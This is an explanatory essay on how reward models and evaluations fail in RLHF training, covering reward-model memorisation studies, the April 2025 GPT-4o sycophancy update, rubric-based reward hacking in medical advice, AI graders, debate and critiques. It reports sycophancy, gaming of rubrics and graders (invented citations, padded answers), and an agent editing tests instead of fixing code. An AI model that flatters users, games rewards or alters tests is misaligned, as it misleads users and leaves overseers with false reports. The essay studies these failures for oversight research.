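Ordinary reward models give no reasons, so Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts by retraining. They trained a reward model 25 times on each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, leaving out about a fifth of the users each time. Every comparison was therefore in the training data for 20 runs and absent from five. They defined memorisation as the difference

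$$P(\text{rater's choice}\mid\text{pair included})-P(\text{rater's choice}\mid\text{pair left out}),$$

where each term is the average probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If it gives 90% to a choice it has seen and 40% when the pair is left out, the difference is 0.5. The researchers then used 84 features of each answer, along with facts about the users and the chatbots, to predict where memorisation was high.

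In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of 21 chatbots had written the answers. The reward model never received the chatbots' names, but it had apparently learned to recognise their styles and score popular chatbots higher. It did badly on pairs left out of training when the rater had rejected a popular chatbot's answer. When such pairs were in the training data, it memorised them as exceptions.

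All the answers in Community Alignment came from one chatbot, so the reward model couldn't use this shortcut. It memorised the choices of users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, but unlike other users, nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. In both datasets, the reward model also relied on simple rules, such as giving higher scores to longer answers and to answers that did what the user asked, and it memorised cases that broke these rules.

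Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward model mostly memorised pairs on which people had a strong preference, where a general rule should have been enough. In PRISM, the training formula partly explains this, because it required a wider gap between scores when the rater's preference was stronger. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the formula had no such term.

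The researchers deliberately overtrained these small, 1-billion-parameter reward models. Training beyond the first pass through the data lowered held-out accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A partial rerun with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. Individual estimates are noisy because there were only five runs per left-out pair. The links between features and memorisation are correlations.

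Even so, the results point to a weakness in the usual check, which tests a reward model on a random held-out sample. In PRISM, that sample contains answers from the same 21 chatbots as the training data, so a reward model that recognises their styles will look more accurate than it is. During reinforcement learning, all the answers come from one policy, which might raise its score by imitating a popular chatbot's style. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out entire chatbots or groups of users instead of random pairs.

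### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several checks can pass together and still be wrong, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began releasing an update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the update, said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

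OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

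OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores agreement with a mistaken user 0.2 lower than a correction, and the thumbs reward scores it 0.3 higher. If the thumbs reward has a share $w$ of the total weight, the combined gap is

$$-0.2\,(1-w)+0.3\,w=0.5\,w-0.2.$$

Training reduces agreement when the weight $w$ is below 40% and increases it when $w$ is above that. A developer could raise $w$ several times, see no harm, and then raise it slightly past 40% and find that training now increases agreement.

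Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. A small group of users also tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process had no test that measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

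The A/B test wasn't an independent check on the new reward, because both relied on whether users liked what they had just read. Suppose an update makes a model agree with mistaken users 50% of the time instead of 30%, and users choose an agreeing answer over a correction 57% of the time, as in the muscle example. If these users compare answers from the two versions and are otherwise indifferent, they will choose the new, more sycophantic version 51.4% of the time. With 100,000 comparisons, that is almost nine standard errors above 50%.

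If $q$ is the true change in quality and $b$ is users' bias towards agreement, the thumbs reward and the A/B test both measure $q+b$ plus some noise, so their results match whether $b$ is zero or large. The expert testers' judgements were noisier but less likely to contain the same $b$, so their disagreement was informative. This is easier to see in hindsight, since expert testers may well have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine.

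By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's background instructions that night to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some users volunteer to try models early. In its first post, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

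Concern about sycophancy continued after the update. Georgetown Law wrote its *Tech Brief* on the episode in response to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". In July 2026, Verhoeven and colleagues still listed excessive agreement with users among the faults researchers frequently report in chat models.

### Checks that can disagree with the reward

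A useful check must be able to fail while the reward is rising. One option is to have new raters compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from partway through training). If each newer answer's reward is 0.5 higher, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the newer answers will win about 62% of the time. If raters split evenly over 400 pairs, the result is almost five standard errors below the prediction, and the reward has probably stopped tracking their preferences. This check would have caught the hack in the first example, but probably not GPT-4o's flattery, because the A/B test was a check of this kind. Raters who didn't write the prompt might be less susceptible to flattery.

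Experts with enough time can catch what ordinary raters miss, such as the factual errors Hosking and colleagues found in authoritative-sounding answers. But their time is expensive, which limits how many answers they can check. If experts check 300 answers from each of two checkpoints, they will almost certainly notice a rise in errors from 10% to 20% but could easily miss one from 20% to 25%.

Developers can score tasks with known answers without relying on anyone's opinion. In the reading study with the three-minute limit, only the answer key showed that rising approval didn't reflect better answers. To test for sycophancy, a developer can ask a model factual questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion and compare the results. But these tests cover only part of what matters, because a model can start encouraging people's anger without any drop in its mathematics and coding scores.

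Developers can also count specific behaviours at regular intervals during training. Distinguishing a 30% rate of agreement with mistaken users from a 37% rate takes about 400 answers from each checkpoint. OpenAI's release process included no such count for sycophancy, and one might have shown the change before any user saw it. However, developers have to count the right behaviours. In the Great Wall example, counting agreement alone would have missed the early spread of the invented quotation.

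By reading the highest-scoring answers, a developer can find a behaviour without having to name it in advance. If a developer draws 1,000 answers to the Great Wall question from the base policy, about three will contain the invented quotation. Reading 20 answers at random gives about a 6% chance of seeing one. If the developer sorts the answers by score and reads the top 20, the quotations come first. On the muscle question, all of the top 20 would agree with the user's false belief, although only 30% of the policy's answers do. This check takes almost no effort and covers the answers where errors do the most damage. But the reader still has to look up the quotation, because an invented one can look real.

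## What can be added to comparisons, and what does each addition fix?

When developers find an invented source among the top-scoring answers, the labels that rewarded it stay the same. To correct those labels, developers need information that raters' choices left out. Score distributions, Nash learning and ensembles mostly make better use of existing labels, and hindsight feedback delays the choice until raters know the outcome. The additions in this section provide new evidence about the answers themselves.

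One example can illustrate every addition. Two answers to the bread question give the same sound advice, but one also cites a baking study that doesn't exist. The citation sounds impressive and few raters look it up, so the answer with the citation wins 62% of comparisons. In Xing's formula from earlier, $\ell=b+a\Delta$, suppose this answer's surface appeal $b$ is 1, the difference in value $\Delta$ is −5 and raters' attention $a$ is 0.1. The log-odds of choosing this answer are then 0.5, which gives the 62%.

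The answer loses its majority once attention rises above 0.2 or its surface appeal falls below 0.5. Collecting more labels changes neither attention nor surface appeal. Xing argues that an oversight method helps only to the extent that it raises attention where it matters, and that choosing better pairs to label is no substitute for raising attention.

### Rubrics

To make a rubric, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria for a prompt and gives each a point value. An AI grader (another language model) marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the points earned divided by the points available.

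A rubric for the bread question might give 3 points for naming the likely cause, 2 for explaining the fix, 2 for citing no invented sources, and 1 each for three extra tips. A careful answer without the tips earns 7 out of 10. If the answer with the invented study includes all the tips, it gains 3 points for them and loses 2 for the study.

| How the rubric works | Careful answer | Answer with the invented study |
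|---|---|---|
| Adds up points; grader misses the invention | 7 | 10 |
| Adds up points; grader catches the invention | 7 | 8 |
| Cause, fix and sources count only together; grader misses the invention | 7 | 10 |
| Cause, fix and sources count only together; grader catches the invention | 7 | 3 |

In the second row, the grader penalizes the false citation, but the wrong answer still wins because its tips add more to the score than the citation subtracts.

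*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same kind of trade-off in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on rubrics that add up points, and tested it on conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. They measured coverage with detailed criteria specific to each conversation, the kind of rubric used in training, and appropriateness with criteria that practising clinicians wrote and training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

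| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added-up points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on added-up points, answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case. Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness, since shortening the answers by 42% did not change it.

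The grouped version sorts the criteria by stage of the consultation. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Easy points are therefore worth much less on their own. If a policy meets each of two criteria half the time, independently, then meeting a third criterion in the same group earns credit only a quarter of the time.

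Even so, grouping recovered only about 38% of the lost appropriateness. Having the grader score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40%, which is some evidence against the idea that rubrics work because they score each item separately. The damage also depended on the subject. Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine but the trained model's in writing and general dialogue. Across seven benchmarks, training on added-up points raised the average score from 39.2 to 45.6, and grouping raised it to 46.9. All the judges were language models, so we don't know how far clinicians would agree.

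A developer can look for this weakness before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the total reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared graders by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, three frontier models rechecked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With the weak grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part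 requirement or giving credit for something the answer only implied.

Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the base model, because the answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues blame failures that the rubrics didn't mention. For example, a rubric for the bread question that never mentioned sources couldn't penalise the invented study. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that adding up points can do similar damage even when the criteria stay the same, and both explanations could be right.

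*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy can't exploit the rubric with a fixed template. But the criteria keep roughly the same relative weights when averaged over many steps, so three tips could probably still offset a false citation.

### AI raters and written principles

A developer can also write general principles and have an AI rater apply them to any pair of answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model use principles from a written list to choose the less harmful answer, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels.

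AI raters are cheap and don't get tired. One with a search tool could look up the baking study in every comparison, which few people would do. One without a search tool has to judge whether the study sounds plausible, and may give it as much credit as people do. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on AI labels learns one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying how training exploits known biases that researchers give to AI graders. It lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the usual exploits.

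Where no answer key exists, researchers can only compare an AI rater's choices with people's. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this with proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, each scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale by a researcher who was strongly confident. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60%.

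Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. If all 19 models in the main comparison were guessing independently, the best would still reach about 60% roughly two times in five. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which counts somewhat against luck. It was the only model tested that did better with longer reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

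Part of the trouble was the order of the proposals, since swapping them changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which cancels a simple preference for the first or second position, but the models most affected by order still tended to score worse. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared one, but only 18 pairs did.

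The comparison may understate what both people and Fable 5 can do. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong worked out that people had about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently couldn't search the web. Experts' preferences may also be a poor guide to which proposals would succeed, and *TASTE* can't detect this because it treats the experts' labels as correct.

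### Automatically checked rewards

If a program can check an answer, developers can train on it without a rater's opinion. They can use the result of the check as the reward or turn it into ordinary preference labels. Lambert describes pairing a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one and labelling the correct one as chosen. For an instruction such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter "g", developers can ask a model for the poem with and without the instruction, then label the version that follows the instruction as chosen.

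For the bread question, a program could search a database of publications for the cited study. This fixes the problem directly because the result doesn't depend on how many raters were impressed. But if developers subtract a penalty from a reward model's score, the penalty has to exceed 0.5, the advantage the answer got from the raters' 62% preference. A smaller penalty would only slow the spread of invented studies.

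The program also checks only that the study exists, so a policy could learn to pass every time by citing a real study about something else. Wang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of checkable rewards. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with made-up working, and an agent that can edit the tests may change them instead of fixing its code.

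Proof checkers such as Lean prevent made-up working from passing as proof because they verify every step. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. Most everyday questions have no comparable checker. For example, a program can confirm that a study exists, but not that the advice suits a nervous beginner.

A rising score during training doesn't prove that the reward contained useful information, even when the checker makes no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier research in which models improved substantially after training on spurious rewards.

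### Critiques and debate

With critiques, an AI model looks for flaws before the rater chooses. If the critic reports that it can't find the baking study, the rater knows what to check. If this raises attention from 0.1 to 0.5, the answer that cites the study falls from 62% of wins to 18%. If only half of the raters follow up on the warning, its share is 40%, and the careful answer still wins more often.

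OpenAI tested this for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). For naturally occurring mistakes in a model's code, evaluators preferred the AI critic's comments to human-written ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports. In the bread example, a false report could turn raters against an answer that cites a real study.

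In a debate, two models defend opposing answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine so that judges could spot invented ones. Both experiments used models that are now old, and a stronger model may be better at defending false claims as well as exposing them.

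A newer paper, *TASTE* by Baig and colleagues, recorded researchers' scores before and after they talked to each other. It reports that discussion, combined with a filter for strong confidence, raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%, though the full results are less encouraging.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
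| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. The only improvement was a nine-point rise among strongly confident researchers, which could easily be chance with 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. The design may also hide some of the benefit, because each pair talked separately and two people could persuade each other of something the other pair never discussed. The transcripts show that discussion corrected some plain errors, such as misreading a proposal. Discussion could also correct an invented citation if one of the two people has looked it up.

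### Reasons, strength of preference and response times

Instead of adding a machine, developers can ask raters for more than a choice. Strength of preference is the easiest addition to collect, and it identifies more reliable labels. For *TASTE* proposals written for different questions, agreement was 64% when the strongly confident researcher had scored them at least one point apart, and 79% when the gap was at least two points. Requiring a two-point gap left only 147 of the 914 comparisons.

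Such a filter mostly keeps the pairs that are easy to judge. It wouldn't remove the invented study, because a rater who finds the citation convincing may feel very sure, and other raters would agree. Giving strong preferences more weight could make the error worse. As noted earlier, response times have a similar limit.

Written reasons are more promising for this case. A rater who explains that the answer "cites research" hasn't noticed the error but has told the developer what to check. One person could then look up the study and correct every label that depended on it. Reasons can also be wrong, as when the AI rater chose a sympathetic answer for its bullet points. Lambert notes that researchers have explored written feedback and labels for individual words much less than comparisons, and that both complicate data collection.

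Raters who didn't write the prompt might be harder to flatter. But Lambert points out that having different people write the prompts and rate the answers is often impractical in a long conversation, because the next message depends on which answer the user liked.

### Are preferences the right target?

All of these additions could be ways of better measuring what people prefer. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are.

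Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are often not settled facts waiting to be measured, because people work them out from values such as honesty and kindness. A ranking records only the resulting preference, not the values behind it. Some values may also have no common scale, so there may be no answer to how much kindness makes up for a given loss of honesty. They would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. In the bread example, the invented citation would be wrong on this view even if every rater liked it, because a good adviser doesn't invent studies.

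Xing still treats preferences as the target, but argues that labels measure them poorly. The preference to recover is the judgement a rater would make after considering everything relevant. An informed rater would reject the invented study, so it loses on this view too.

The two positions lead to different results when informed people still disagree. Some users want a chatbot to give an opinion on a controversial question and others want it to stay neutral, and fact-checking won't change that. Better elicitation would describe the split more accurately but wouldn't determine what the chatbot should do. A role standard would, but someone has to choose the standard first, and the people negotiating it would presumably start from their own preferences. Standards also have to be turned into rewards before they can affect training, and a lot can go wrong at that step, as the medical rubrics show.

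The positions may be closer than they sound. Xing defines the target as the judgement the developer wants raters to make "under the intended criterion", so the definition already includes a standard. The case against raw preferences, meaning whatever people click on after a quick look, seems strong. But it is less clear that abandoning informed preferences would gain much for questions like the one about bread, where both approaches recommend checking the citation.

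### What laboratories still use human comparisons for

The leading laboratories disclose little about this, but their practice seems mixed. DeepSeek has replaced conventional reward models with rubric-based evaluation for tasks that are hard to verify, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind still list human preferences among their training materials. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders therefore can't check how much difference the human labels make.

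Human labels are expensive. Lambert describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as small. Old labels also lose value, because developers need labels for answers from the current family of models. Developers therefore have a good reason to use people mainly where cheaper signals fail.

Research judgement is one of those places. Baig and colleagues write on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that evaluating models on the tasks that are hardest to verify requires human judgement as the ground truth. People also set the standard for automated graders. Mahmoud and colleagues justified their panel of three frontier models partly by showing that it matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other. In the medical experiment, the detailed rubric showed an improvement, but clinicians' criteria showed that the advice had become worse.
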